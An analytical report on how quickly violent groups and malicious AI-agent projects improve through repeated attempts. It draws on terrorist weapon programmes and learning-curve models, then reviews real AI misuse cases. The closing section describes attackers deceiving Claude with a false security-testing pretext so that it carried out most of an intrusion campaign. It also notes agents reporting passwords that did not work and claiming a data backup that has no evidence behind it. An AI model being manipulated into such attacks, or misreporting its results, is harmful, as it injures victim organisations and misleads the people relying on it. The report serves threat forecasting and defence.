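Groups with outside help could answer a new defence much faster. RAND compares the IRA with Hizballah, the Lebanese group that Iran sponsors. When an opponent jammed its radio-controlled bombs, Hizballah got better equipment from its sponsors. The IRA had to adapt its own equipment, which took time and skilled people away from other work. In Iraq, Iran supplied Shia militias with armour-piercing bombs, which spared them years of failed designs.

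| Programme | Period | Versions | Recorded failures | Outside help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRA mortars | 1972 to the mid-1990s | At least 15 | Stray shells, duds and deaths among the crews | Some foreign arms, but the IRA built the mortars itself | Nine killed at Newry, 13 years after first use |
| Hamas rockets | From 2001 | Several generations | About 15 per cent fell inside Gaza in 2021 | Rockets, money and training from Iran | Range up about 60-fold, few deaths per launch |
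| Islamic State weapons and drones | 2014 to 2017 | Standard shells and adapted commercial drones | No reliable count | Shop-bought drones and foreign suppliers | Routine drone bombing within months of the first killing |
| Roadside bombs in Iraq | 2003 to 2011 | Too many builders to count | Casualties per bomb fell severalfold by 2007 | Iranian supplies to some militias | About half of American combat deaths |

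On the five-stage maturity scale, the IRA's mortars and Hamas's rockets went straight to field use, long before they were reliable. Printed guns mostly developed in the opposite order, with designs that worked years before many criminals wanted them. A determined attacker can therefore start using a poor weapon early and test it through the attacks themselves.

The intervals in the table (thirteen years, 32 months and a few months) are between different milestones, so their ratios mean little and they don't give one typical speed. But the groups that had to do more of the work themselves took longer. The IRA designed and built its mortars, Hamas combined its own rockets with Iranian help, and Islamic State bought a finished aircraft.

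### Aum Shinrikyo's money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo had advantages that most insurgents lack. The Japanese cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Its inner circle included a physician, a chemist with a master's degree and a virologist, Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme. The cult started with biological weapons in 1990, resumed work on them in 1992 after a pause, and attempted attacks on targets that included two US naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. None of these attacks is known to have made anyone ill. One member who fell into a tank of supposedly deadly poison nearly drowned but showed no sign of illness afterwards.

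The chemical programme's attacks with the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 20 people in total, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Estimates of the injured in Tokyo vary. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, put the number of people treated in hospital at 6,000. Olson (1999), in an article also called *Aum Shinrikyo*, gives just under 3,800 injured, of whom nearly 1,000 needed hospital care. Olson's figure of nearly 1,000 is probably the best guide to the weapon's physical effect, because many frightened people went to hospital without serious poisoning.

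Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, began interviewing imprisoned members of the cult, several of them on death row, about three years before the first edition of the study came out in 2011. Danzig and colleagues attribute the cult's difficulties to its organisation as much as to its science. A small group of leaders did most of the weapons work, which kept it secret but cut the programme off from people with the skills it needed. The hierarchy got projects started and funded quickly, but left decisions about them to people poorly placed to judge. Leaders also exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. The cult preferred to make things itself even when buying them would have been more efficient.

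Endo also lacked the hands-on skill that biological work demanded. Growing bacteria takes what Danzig called a "hands-on feel", and Endo had trained on viruses. A properly trained chemist could get further by following written instructions. Danzig and colleagues conclude that chemical weapons are more accessible than biological ones for a group that wants to kill many people, although Aum had serious trouble spreading either kind effectively.

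RAND judged in 2005 that both programmes were unsuccessful. Danzig and colleagues agree about the biological programme but think the chemical one had achieved more than the Tokyo attack revealed. In their second edition, they conclude that the cult made substantial amounts of sarin in the laboratory but never achieved factory production. Tomomasa Nakagawa, the cult physician who became one of their main informants, believed that mass production was only a few years away. He knew the programme well, but nobody can test his estimate, and people inside failed projects often think they were close to success.

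Danzig and colleagues read Aum's failures as a warning, because the cult persisted through accidents and failed attacks until one of its programmes worked. Asahara instead came to suspect that American warnings about biological terrorism were meant to lure groups like his into wasting their time. After the Tokyo attack, senior public figures in the United States predicted a mass-casualty attack by terrorists with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). About 25 years after Aum was active, no attack on that scale had followed. Aum is good evidence that persistence can overcome repeated failure, but a forecaster also needs to know how many groups persist, which a study of one group can't show.

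### Written knowledge and practical know-how

Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, disputes the common belief that terrorists can train themselves online. Kenney distinguishes techne, abstract technical knowledge that a manual can record, from mētis, or practical know-how, and argues that online material provides little mētis, so it can't reliably replace training camps and experience. RAND makes much the same distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, and adds that people usually pass on tacit knowledge face to face.

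The IRA fits this account well. It reportedly took its first mortar plans from military reference books, but still needed years of firing to produce a dangerous weapon. Even factory-made weapons took practice. The IRA's early attacks with rocket-propelled grenades achieved little because its members had no experience with them. Hizballah's sponsors gave it anti-tank missiles and training, but the methods they taught left its crews exposed to counterattack, and it had to work out safer ones itself.

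Experts also travelled, which is further evidence that documents weren't enough. In August 2001 Colombian authorities arrested two IRA members and a representative of its political wing, Sinn Féin, at Bogotá airport. Grey Dynamics says that the group included the IRA's leading explosives engineer and its mortar expert, and that they had come to teach the FARC guerrillas. The men denied it. In 2004 a court acquitted them of training guerrillas, but an appeal court convicted them later that year. If the appeal court was right, the FARC thought it worth bringing in instructors from overseas to teach what it could have tried to learn from a book.

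Training doesn't guarantee success either. On 7 July 2005, four bombers killed 52 people on London's transport system. Two weeks later a second group tried to repeat the attack, and none of its bombs exploded properly. The leaders of both groups had trained in Pakistan.

Some people have also succeeded with little or no known training. Anders Behring Breivik, a far-right extremist, built a bomb alone on a rented farm, drawing heavily on the internet, and killed eight people with it in Oslo in July 2011. The brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 and killed three people had instructions from an al-Qaeda online magazine, although prosecutors suspected that somebody had also trained or helped them. These cases, which came after Kenney's article, are consistent with its claim that online learning is unreliable, since many other would-be bombers failed. But they show that unreliable methods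 can kill people when enough would-be bombers try them.

When someone prints a firearm, the printer follows a design file and performs a step that once required a skilled person. Design files and step-by-step guides like the FGC-9's therefore provided much more of the necessary skill than a bomb manual does, but not all of it, as Daniel Harris's failed attempt to print a gun showed.

Islamic State's drones fit the same pattern, though the skill was built into a product rather than a file. Kenney's distinction works better when applied to each step of a task than to a whole weapon. At each step, someone assessing a project can ask whether a person must supply the skill or a machine, a purchased part or an outside helper can. If only one step still requires practice, the time needed to learn it may determine how long the whole project takes, however good the manual is for the other steps.

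Ideology also affects how much people rely on written material. Far-right offenders have been more likely than jihadists to learn online, probably because jihadists have had more access to camps and conflicts abroad.

### Failures that taught and failures that didn't

RAND divides organisational learning into four processes: acquiring information, interpreting it, distributing it to the people who need it and storing it so that it survives the loss of any one member. A group learns from failure only if all four work. For example, the IRA members who fired mortars could see where a shell had landed, but the group's engineers could correct the design only after someone told them.

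The kind of failure also affected how much a group could learn. A mortar crew that misses can use the crater's distance from the target to adjust the next shot. Aum's biological attacks produced no casualties, and its leaders afterwards variously blamed the material, the spraying equipment and the wind. Tests on mice found no poisonous effect, but some mice died anyway, which Nakagawa thought left room for doubt. Because there were several possible causes and the leadership rewarded good news, the cult learned very little from each failed attack. The number of attempts would therefore be a poor measure of its experience.

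Builders also had to survive their mistakes for a group to learn from them. The IRA lost some of its early experience because builders who died in accidents couldn't explain what they had done wrong. Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian group linked to al-Qaeda, also lost members this way. Almost half of the 38 bombs it planted on Christmas Eve 2000 failed to go off, but its main bomb-makers survived and learned from the failure. Less than two years later, the group killed 202 people in Bali.

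Records let other people use what the survivors knew. The Tamil Tigers, who fought the Sri Lankan government, reportedly reviewed their past operations to improve their intelligence gathering. Islamic State's drone units filled in forms for individual flights, and several of the groups RAND studied wrote training manuals. But police and soldiers can capture records. Most of what outsiders know about Islamic State's drone administration comes from documents left behind in Mosul.

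RAND found that groups with somewhere safe to experiment seemed to have a great advantage over groups without. The IRA had remote areas and the border with the Irish Republic, Islamic State had Mosul, and Hamas had Gaza after Israeli troops withdrew in 2005. The other great advantage was a stable team. One IRA unit in South Armagh kept many of the same members for years. It made fewer mistakes, had fewer arrests than any other brigade area and often introduced the IRA's new weapons.

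RAND counts a change as learning only if it benefits the group, so its finding that good learners are more dangerous is partly true by definition. RAND also picked five groups with a reputation for innovation and mentions others only briefly, such as Black Star in Greece, which never moved beyond gas-canister bombs and burning cars. Safe places, records and stable teams are good things to look for in a project, but RAND doesn't estimate how much each one contributes to the speed of progress.

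Secrecy slowed learning even when it helped a group survive. When informers and arrests threatened the IRA, it split into small cells that were supposed to have little contact. RAND describes the change as incomplete, because members still had to meet to pass on skills. Aum was stricter, limiting its weapons work to a small circle, and it lacked expertise as a result.

The loss of an expert had very different effects in different groups. Hamas's rockets kept improving after Israel killed Adnan al-Ghoul, one of their main developers, in October 2004, evidently because enough other people knew the work. Indonesian police killed Azahari Husin, Jemaah Islamiyah's best-known bomb-maker, in November 2005, and the network carried out no major bombing in the country until July 2009. The police were also arresting many other members, so his death alone can't explain the 44-month gap.

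Arrests could interrupt a programme even when the police didn't know it existed. In the autumn of 1990 Japanese police arrested three Aum leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It didn't take up biological weapons again until 1992.

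## Fitting a learning curve to repeated attempts

The histories of bombs and rockets suggest that practice helped their makers, but few of them record how much practice it took. A learning curve shows how performance changes with the amount of practice. The best-known example comes from aircraft factories, where the American engineer Theodore Wright observed in the 1930s that the labour needed for one more aircraft fell by 20 per cent every time total production doubled, as *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) recounts. If the 100th aircraft took 1,000 hours, the 200th would take 800 and the 400th 640. Researchers have since found the same relation, now known as Wright's law, in other industries, typically with a fall of 5 to 30 per cent per doubling. Nuclear power is an exception, and has generally become more expensive as countries built more plants.

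Improvement slows under Wright's law because each doubling takes more aircraft than the one before. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) offers an explanation that treats experience as the set of situations a learner already knows how to handle. Someone who keeps meeting the same few situations masters them quickly and then has little left to learn. When many situations are rare, the learner keeps running into new ones, so progress is slower but lasts much longer. Wright's law describes this second case, which probably also includes attacks on varied and changing targets.

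### The progress curve

To apply Wright's law to attacks, replace the labour per aircraft with the time between one attack and the next:

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

T(1) is the interval between the first attack and the second, and T(n) is the nth interval. The escalation exponent, b, sets how fast the intervals shrink. They stay the same if b is zero and grow if b is negative. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on investing in new technologies, gives a conversion that, applied here, means each doubling of n cuts the interval by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b). Wright's 20 per cent corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

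Suppose that T(1) is 100 days.

| Exponent b | Cut per doubling | 25th interval | First 25 intervals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100 days | 2,500 days |
| 0.32 | 20% | 35 days | 1,231 days |
| 0.5 | 29% | 20 days | 864 days |
| 1 | 50% | 4 days | 382 days |

A group with b = 1 therefore completes 26 attacks in about a year, while one with b = 0.5 needs well over two years. The early intervals take up much of the time in both cases; at b = 1, the first four account for 208 of the 382 days. Every figure in the last two columns is proportional to T(1), so all of them would double if the first interval was really 200 days. This is a weakness because T(1) is a single observation, and outsiders can easily miss a group's first attack.

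To estimate b, a forecaster plots the length of each interval against its number, using logarithmic scales on both axes. A progress curve then becomes a straight line, and b is how steeply the line falls.

### Fatal days in Afghanistan and Iraq

*Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (Johnson, Carran and colleagues, 2011) fitted this curve to the deaths of coalition soldiers in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003, both up to the summer of 2010. It treated each province separately and used as its unit the "fatal day", a day on which hostile activity killed at least one soldier in the province. It left out attacks that killed no soldiers because those happened almost every day.

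The fitted exponent b varied widely around 0.5. It was close to zero in some provinces and above 1 in a few. Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* reports that the rate of fatal attacks held steady in Kabul and Zabul, which Johnson took as a sign that the military was containing the escalation. In Iraq, the intervals between attacks began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge, and the exponents turned negative. Johnson and colleagues point out that this counts against the idea that attacks became more frequent simply because there were more soldiers to attack.

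They also found that provinces with a slow start escalated faster. Across the Afghan provinces, the relation was close to a straight line:

b = 0.91 × log₁₀ T(1) − 1.25

A province with a T(1) of 30 days would have a b of about 0.1, while one with a T(1) of 300 days would have a b of about 1. The line accounts for roughly 90 per cent of the variation in b. If the line is reliable, a forecaster needs only the first two fatal days in a province to estimate all the later ones. Johnson and colleagues tried this for Kandahar, Kabul and Farah. Their predictions followed the real dates fairly well over years, although the real intervals tended to become longer than predicted.

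Some of this pattern probably comes from the fitting, though Johnson and colleagues consider it remarkable because they would expect independent provinces to be scattered at random. A fitted line passes through the middle of its data, so a higher left end means a steeper slope. The formula implies that all the provincial curves cross near the 13th interval, at about 24 days. Provinces with similar intervals in the middle of their records would produce much the same relation, even if they had no influence on one another. The formula may still be useful for prediction in those two wars, but it is weak evidence of a general law, and there is no reason to apply its numbers to software.

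### The arms race behind b = 0.5

Johnson and colleagues explain the exponents by imagining a race between the insurgents, whom they call the Red Queen, and the military, the Blue King. The insurgents have a lead, which grows when they adapt and shrinks when the military responds. The larger the lead, the more often the insurgents kill a soldier.

The real causes of each change are too complicated to model, so Johnson and colleagues treat each change as a coin toss. Heads adds one step to the lead and tails removes one. After n tosses, the typical distance from the starting point is the square root of n, which is 5 steps after 25 tosses and 10 after 100. If the rate of fatal days is proportional to the lead, that rate also grows as the square root of n. The interval between fatal days is the inverse of the rate, so it shrinks as n^(−0.5), which gives b = 0.5.

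The exponent b depends on how the military adapts. It is 1 if the military never adapts, because every step then favors the insurgents and their lead grows in proportion to n, and near zero if the military answers each advance promptly, because the lead then stays near zero. The model also accounts for the many provinces, including half of the 18 in Iraq, that had too few fatal days to fit a curve. They correspond to the coin-toss races, about half of the total, in which the Blue King is ahead most of the time.

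This account is hard to test. The square-root rule describes the average of many races, and any single race can differ greatly from it. The model can also fit any exponent from zero to above 1, depending on how well the military adapts, and nobody measured adaptation separately. An observed b of 0.5 is therefore consistent with the arms race but is not strong evidence for it.

*The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a critique on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, also objects to the data. The analysis included about 440 fatal bombings in Afghanistan, or about 2 per cent of the bombs troops had recorded there, which numbered at least 21,000 including those found before they exploded. In Iraq the share was about 1.4 per cent. The critique adds that the model leaves out civilians, whose support both sides were fighting for, and that Johnson and colleagues did not test it properly against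 rival explanations. The low share matters most to a forecaster because if insurgents planted ten times as many bombs, each no more likely to kill than before, fatal days would come much more often and the curve would look like learning.

### Recruitment and the labour constraint

Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, offer a rival explanation that does not require learning. They studied terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2008, using experts' size estimates for nearly 400 organisations and attack dates for a wider set of 910.

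The median interval between an organisation's attacks fell from 124 days after its first attack to 35 days after its 12th and 21 days after its 25th. Clauset and Gleditsch fitted a curve to all the intervals and got an exponent of 1.0, with a standard error of 0.1.

The median intervals fall more slowly than an exponent of 1 predicts, at a rate closer to b = 0.5. Starting from 124 days, an exponent of 1 would bring the interval after the 25th attack down to 5 days, but the actual median was four times that. Part of the difference arises because the database records only dates, so no interval can be shorter than a day, and the statistical model allows for this while the raw medians don't. The later medians also cover only the organisations that kept attacking, and fewer than a quarter of all the organisations carried out more than ten attacks. The medians are a better guide to how long a typical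 group waits, because the exponent of 1 describes an underlying trend that the recorded intervals only partly follow.

Typical intervals can also understate how long a series of attacks takes. Adding up the intervals on a curve that starts at 124 days with b = 0.5 puts the 12th attack less than two years after the first, but the median time for groups that got that far was 4.4 years. A few very long pauses add a lot to the total time while barely changing the median interval.

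Clauset and Gleditsch propose an explanation that starts from the labour constraint, meaning that the number of available people limits how many attacks a group can make. When a small cell carries out an attack, the publicity brings in recruits, who form new cells. Each cell takes as long as before to prepare an attack, but more cells are working at the same time, so the group attacks more often. The additional attacks bring in more recruits, who form more cells.

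Suppose a group has one cell after its first attack, each cell needs 100 days per attack, and each later attack brings in enough recruits for another cell. The average interval between attacks is 50 days after the second attack and 4 days after the 25th. These intervals follow the progress curve with b = 1, although no cell has become faster. If some of the recruits go into other work, such as a political wing, b falls below 1.

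If this is right, bigger groups should attack more often. In a sample of 80 organisations, those with shorter intervals between deadly attacks did tend to be larger. The test is fairly rough, because experts estimated only each group's maximum size, to the nearest power of ten, and they may have judged a group to be large partly because it attacked so often. But it does use evidence other than the attack dates. Clauset and Gleditsch's main objection to Johnson's arms-race model is that it lacks such evidence, since it never specifies which real events move the two sides forward or back.

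They also argue that learning plays a smaller part than growth, because efficiency gains on top of recruitment would push b above 1. That doesn't follow if each attack brings in fewer recruits than the last. In that case recruitment alone would produce a b below 1, and learning could raise it to the observed value. Separating the two causes requires a count of members over time as well as the exponent.

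Attacks did not become deadlier with experience. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups with more than 100 attacks behind them killed 5.1. Experienced groups killed more people in total because they attacked more often. However, *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* finds that deaths rose in the run-up to especially deadly attacks. The intervals between attacks shortened during the first half of these sequences and lengthened during the second, perhaps because larger attacks take longer to prepare. The two findings are compatible because a sequence chosen for ending in a very deadly attack is more likely than an average one to show escalation.

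Clauset and Gleditsch's reasoning depends on attacks being impossible to automate. They argue that people have to conceive each attack and plan it around a particular target. They expected this constraint to be weaker for cyber attacks, but thought that even these would probably not scale up "without advances in general artificial intelligence". An autonomous agent is an attempt to remove the constraint through such advances, by doing work that would otherwise require another recruit.

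Removing the labour constraint would not necessarily make the curve steeper. Someone who could run 25 copies of an agent from the start would have the output of 25 cells without recruiting anyone. The intervals between attacks might stay at 4 days throughout, so b would be zero. That attacker would complete 26 attacks in 100 days, compared with 382 days for the recruiting group with b = 1. Similarly, Al-Qaeda in the Land of Two Rivers, one of the organisations in the data, attacked frequently from its first recorded attack because it had already grown under another name. A forecaster who watches only for acceleration would miss an attacker like this, so T(1) deserves as much attention as b.

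### When failure leads to progress

Neither recruitment nor an arms race explains why some people improve after failing while others, with just as many attempts, do not. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, built a model of this difference. It works as follows:

1. An attempt consists of many separate components, each with a quality score between 0 and 1.
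2. Before the next attempt, the person looks at the last k attempts and finds the best version of each component. Its score is x*.
3. The person makes a new version with probability (1 − x*)^α and otherwise reuses the best one.
4. A new version takes one unit of time and receives a random score, so it may turn out worse. Reusing an old version takes no time.

The parameter k represents the person's memory, and α describes how readily the person leaves a good component alone. With α = 0.5, the person has a 50% chance of remaking a component that scores 0.75 and a 10% chance of remaking one that scores 0.99. A higher α would lower both chances.

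If k is zero, every attempt starts from nothing, and neither speed nor average quality improves. If the person remembers everything, the time per attempt falls along a curve like Wright's. One might expect the rate of improvement to rise gradually between these extremes. Instead, the model has a threshold at

k* = 1/α

When k is below k*, the time per attempt settles at a constant level and quality stops improving after a few attempts, which Yin and colleagues call stagnation. When k is above k*, speed and quality both keep improving, which they call progression. The exponent for time is 1 − k*/k while k lies between k* and k* + 1. Beyond that, the exponent stays at 1/(k* + 1), however much more the person remembers.

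With α = 0.5, k* is 2. Someone who remembers one or two attempts stagnates, with a time exponent of zero, while someone who remembers three or more has an exponent of 1/3, the fastest progress the model allows. In the long run, an exponent of 1/3 cuts the time per attempt by about 21 per cent with each doubling of the number of attempts, which is very close to the rate Wright found in aircraft factories.

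The threshold exists because excellent components are rare and a person can lose them. With α = 0.5, a version scoring 0.99 or better appears about once in every 100 new versions. Someone who remembers one attempt loses such a version the first time they remake it, after about ten attempts on average and long before they are likely to find another. Someone who remembers three attempts loses it only after three remakes in a row, so it typically lasts for hundreds of attempts. Good components then accumulate, and the person has fewer components left to remake.

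In a real group, k would depend on factors such as written records, test logs and whether experienced members survive. A software project that saves every old version keeps almost all of its past code, but the reasons an attack failed may still be lost. Nobody has measured k or α for an armed group, so the threshold is more useful as a reason to ask what a project keeps from its failures than as a number to calculate.

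### The evidence from terrorist attacks

Yin and colleagues tested the model on scientists' grant applications, start-up companies and 170,350 terrorist attacks by 3,178 organisations between 1970 and 2017. They counted an attack as a success if it killed at least one person. They compared organisations that succeeded after a run of failures with organisations that never succeeded and had been inactive for at least five years.

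The two groups had made similar numbers of failed attempts, and their first attacks wounded similar numbers of people. But organisations that later killed someone wounded more people in their second attack than in their first, while the others did not improve significantly. The intervals between failures also shrank in the first group, with an exponent of 0.67 (standard error 0.14), but showed no clear trend in the other. When Yin and colleagues compared each organisation only with itself, the exponent fell to 0.41 (standard error 0.17). Both estimates are compatible with 0.5, but they cover only the first four failures, because few organisations failed more than four times before killing someone.

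A difference in timing appeared as early as the second failure. The result was fairly strong for grants and start-ups, with p-values below 0.01. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the two groups were really the same. For terrorism it was 0.0499, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so a few misdated attacks could have pushed it above the cut-off. A defender therefore shouldn't treat a shorter second interval as a reliable warning that a group is about to succeed.

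Counting deaths is also a crude way to define success, since some attackers only want to destroy property. Yin and colleagues repeated the analysis using only assassinations, bombings and assaults, which usually target people, and got similar results. Recruitment is a harder problem. It could produce part of the same pattern, because a growing organisation attacks more often and may become more likely to kill someone. Yin and colleagues reject Clauset and Gleditsch's model because it fixes the exponent at 1 and doesn't account for the quality of attacks. That is a fair objection to the simplest version of the model, but it doesn't show that growth was unimportant.

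### How a good fit can mislead

Intervals can shrink for many reasons. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (Garcia-Bernardo, Dodds and Johnson, 2014) applied the progress curve to American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen. The exponent was strongly positive at first and later strongly negative. The targets had no air defences and could do little to stop the strikes directly, so an arms race was an unlikely explanation. The paper instead attributes both phases to the attacker's own resources, which grew with investment and then ran into political and other limits. Johnson has therefore used the same formula to describe two quite different processes.

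Persistence can also look like learning. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of success on every run has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 runs and a 90 per cent chance in 22. A chart of its best result so far would rise steadily, although the agent was no more likely to succeed on the last run than on the first. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study of how AI agents learn from their environments, rejects this type of curve for its own data, where progress seemed to build on what the agent had already achieved. To tell persistence from learning on a new project, a forecaster needs the success rate of each batch of runs, with failed runs counted.

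Improvement across attempts can also come from the passage of time instead of practice. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Wright's law with the simpler assumption that costs fall at a steady rate over time. If total production also grows at a steady rate, the two give nearly the same forecasts, and we can't tell from past data which is right. This problem is severe for agent projects, because other people release better models while the attempts accumulate.

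Further observations can help to separate these explanations.

| Possible cause | What should also be visible |
|---|---|
| Learning | The same people need less time or succeed more often |
| Recruitment | Membership grows, but each cell is no faster |
| Weaker defence | Different attackers speed up against the same kind of target |
| More resources | Spending or equipment increases before attacks do |
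| Better tools from outside | Unconnected groups speed up at about the same time, whatever their experience |

The fitted curve also depends on whose attempts the forecaster counts. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) finds that countries benefit from one another's use of renewable energy, so a country's own installations understate the experience behind its costs. The Urutau's makers likewise built on other people's designs. A curve fitted only to a project's own attempts would make such developers look like unusually fast learners.

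Sorting cases by outcome causes the same problem here as it did with gun designs. Yin and colleagues' exponents describe only the organisations that went on to kill someone, but a comparable number never did. It would be sounder to first estimate the chance that a new project will progress at all, then apply the curve only to the share of projects expected to progress.

An exponent fitted to a short series can change greatly when one more attempt is added. The two intervals between the Liberator and the second version of the FGC-9, 82 and 13 months, give a b of about 2.7, which predicts the next major printed gun within five months. It took 40 months, and including that interval lowers b to about 0.9. Yin and colleagues could measure only four failures per organisation, but they had many organisations to average over. Someone studying a single project cannot average in this way, and should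 try a range of exponents, perhaps from 0 to 1, instead of relying on one fitted value.

Finally, attack frequency is a poor measure of weapon quality, as the roadside bombs in Iraq showed. Forecasters therefore can't use an exponent estimated from attack dates to predict when a design will become reliable. They have to fit a curve to a closer measure of quality, such as the share of attempts that succeed or the hours of human help each attempt needs.

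## How malicious agent projects have developed since 2023

The malicious agent project ChaosGPT achieved nothing in April 2023. By November 2026, attackers were regularly using agents in real break-ins, and criminals and state-backed groups were using ARTEX against banks, ministries and technology companies. But people still chose the victims, and most attempts failed in the few campaigns where investigators counted the targets.

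Hardly anyone has counted every attempt to build a malicious agent, and the same is true of printed guns. But records of these projects roughly describe how much work people did themselves, which is closer to a measure of quality than the dates of attacks are.

### ChaosGPT

In early April 2023 an anonymous person posted a video of an agent called ChaosGPT. The agent ran on Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's language models in a loop, and its owner had given it five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality. It searched for the most destructive weapons, found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb tested in 1961, and posted about it on Twitter. It also asked a second agent for help, but that agent refused. Twitter suspended ChaosGPT's account later that month.

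ChaosGPT failed partly because the models of 2023 lost track of long tasks. It also had the wrong tools, since it couldn't get a nuclear weapon with a web browser and a Twitter account. Nor could it measure its progress, because search results didn't show whether it was any closer to destroying humanity. A computer break-in gives much better feedback, because the attacker can see whether a login worked. The IRA's mortar crews had a similar advantage over Aum's biologists, who couldn't tell why nobody had fallen ill.

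ChaosGPT never completed its task, so it doesn't reach even the demonstration stage.

### Extortion and espionage with Claude in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude did much of the work of breaking in, then analysed the victims' financial records to suggest how much each could pay. Anthropic published no figures for ransoms paid or failed break-ins, so it is hard to judge from the number of victims how profitable or reliable the method was.

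In November Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers persuaded Claude that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences. They tried to break into about 30 organisations, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation by itself, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Only a few of the attempts succeeded.

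The 80 to 90 per cent figure is a share of the work, but people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The figure also depends on what is counted. An agent can send several requests a second, so if commands are counted, it will appear to do nearly everything, even if a person makes every important decision.

Claude also made mistakes. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as stolen secrets, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence that would let others check its account.

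Anthropic later gave the campaign its highest risk score, although the attackers used only about as many techniques as a medium-risk group. They differed in using an agent to link those techniques. Anthropic expected the scaffold to become what separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest. If that is right, a good free scaffold should matter more than any single new hacking technique.

### Firewalls in more than 55 countries

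Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, Russian-speaking criminals gained access to more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries, or about 15 a day. A firewall controls the traffic entering and leaving a network, so an intruder who takes one over can often get further inside. Amazon investigated the campaign in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). The criminals relied on weak passwords and on login pages that anyone on the internet could reach, and did not use any new weakness.

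Amazon judged that the attackers had limited skill and had used commercial AI services to plan their steps and write their tools. In their own notes, the attackers recorded repeated failures against all but the easiest targets, and they usually abandoned a well-defended network for a weaker one. AI had allowed them to attack many more victims (volume uplift) but had not made them much better at attacking difficult ones.

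The security company Team Cymru later linked a server used in the campaign to CyberStrikeAI, a free framework for offensive AI agents. If the criminals relied on it, the campaign is an early case of attackers using a framework built by strangers. People also ran more of this operation than they did of the espionage campaign.

### JadePuffer and the lost key

In late June 2026 an attacker used an agent to break into a company's database server, encrypt some of its records and leave a ransom note. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, gave the attacker that name and described the incident as the first documented ransomware attack that a language model carried out from start to finish. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, which sells cloud security.

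Clark's best evidence is the timing. After a failed login, the agent sent a corrected set of commands within 31 seconds and logged in 11 seconds later. The correction addressed the specific cause of the failure, and a person could not have diagnosed that cause and written such a long correction in 31 seconds. The agent adapted to several other errors in the same way during an operation of more than 600 sets of commands. It also left comments explaining why it had picked certain databases, which people seldom do in code they will use only once.

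The agent corrected one error in 31 seconds, but the whole attack took longer, and an earlier search for a way out of the database lasted about eight minutes. Roey Eliyahu, who runs the security company Salt Security, therefore went too far when he said the time between the first warning and serious damage was now "measured in seconds, not hours", as reported in ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*.

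A person did more of the work than "end to end" suggests. Clark told CyberScoop that a human had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*). The agent also had a working password for the victim's database. Sysdig never saw the agent find this password, so someone had probably stolen it earlier.

Critics also pointed to how badly the extortion went. The agent encrypted 1,342 records with a random key, displayed the key once without saving it, then deleted the originals, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. Scholes (2026) reports in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* that Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, saw this as the work of an amateur and objected that much of the coverage had forgotten the person directing the agent.

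Walton also said that the attacker had given no Bitcoin address, but the ransom note quoted by Clark contains one. Bitcoin's technical documentation uses that address as an example, but the wallet is real and has received about 46 bitcoin over the years. Either the model copied a familiar example and directed the ransom to a stranger, or the attacker happens to control that wallet. Clark can't rule out either, though the first seems much more likely. There is also no evidence for the agent's claim that it saved a copy of the stolen data.

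An attacker who has lost the decryption key can still collect one ransom, because the victim may not know that the key is gone. But later victims have little reason to pay an attacker who never restores anything. The agent was good at steps that gave it an immediate result, such as logging in, but failed at those whose success would become clear only days later, when somebody tried to pay or to decrypt the data.

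Sysdig found that after the company published its report, JadePuffer returned to the server it had first used as a way in, this time with a purpose-built ransomware program instead of improvised code. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* dates this second report to 20 July, less than a month after the original attack. The new program could be a sign that the attacker learned from failure, but it would look much the same if the attacker had bought it.

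Some of Clark's wording suggests that the entry server was a decoy Sysdig had set up to observe attackers, although he doesn't say so. He mentions "planted" text that the agent read and files that it saved inside a "jail". A decoy would explain how Sysdig could follow the agent in such detail. It would also mean that the second visit harmed no real company.

### ARTEX from release to removal

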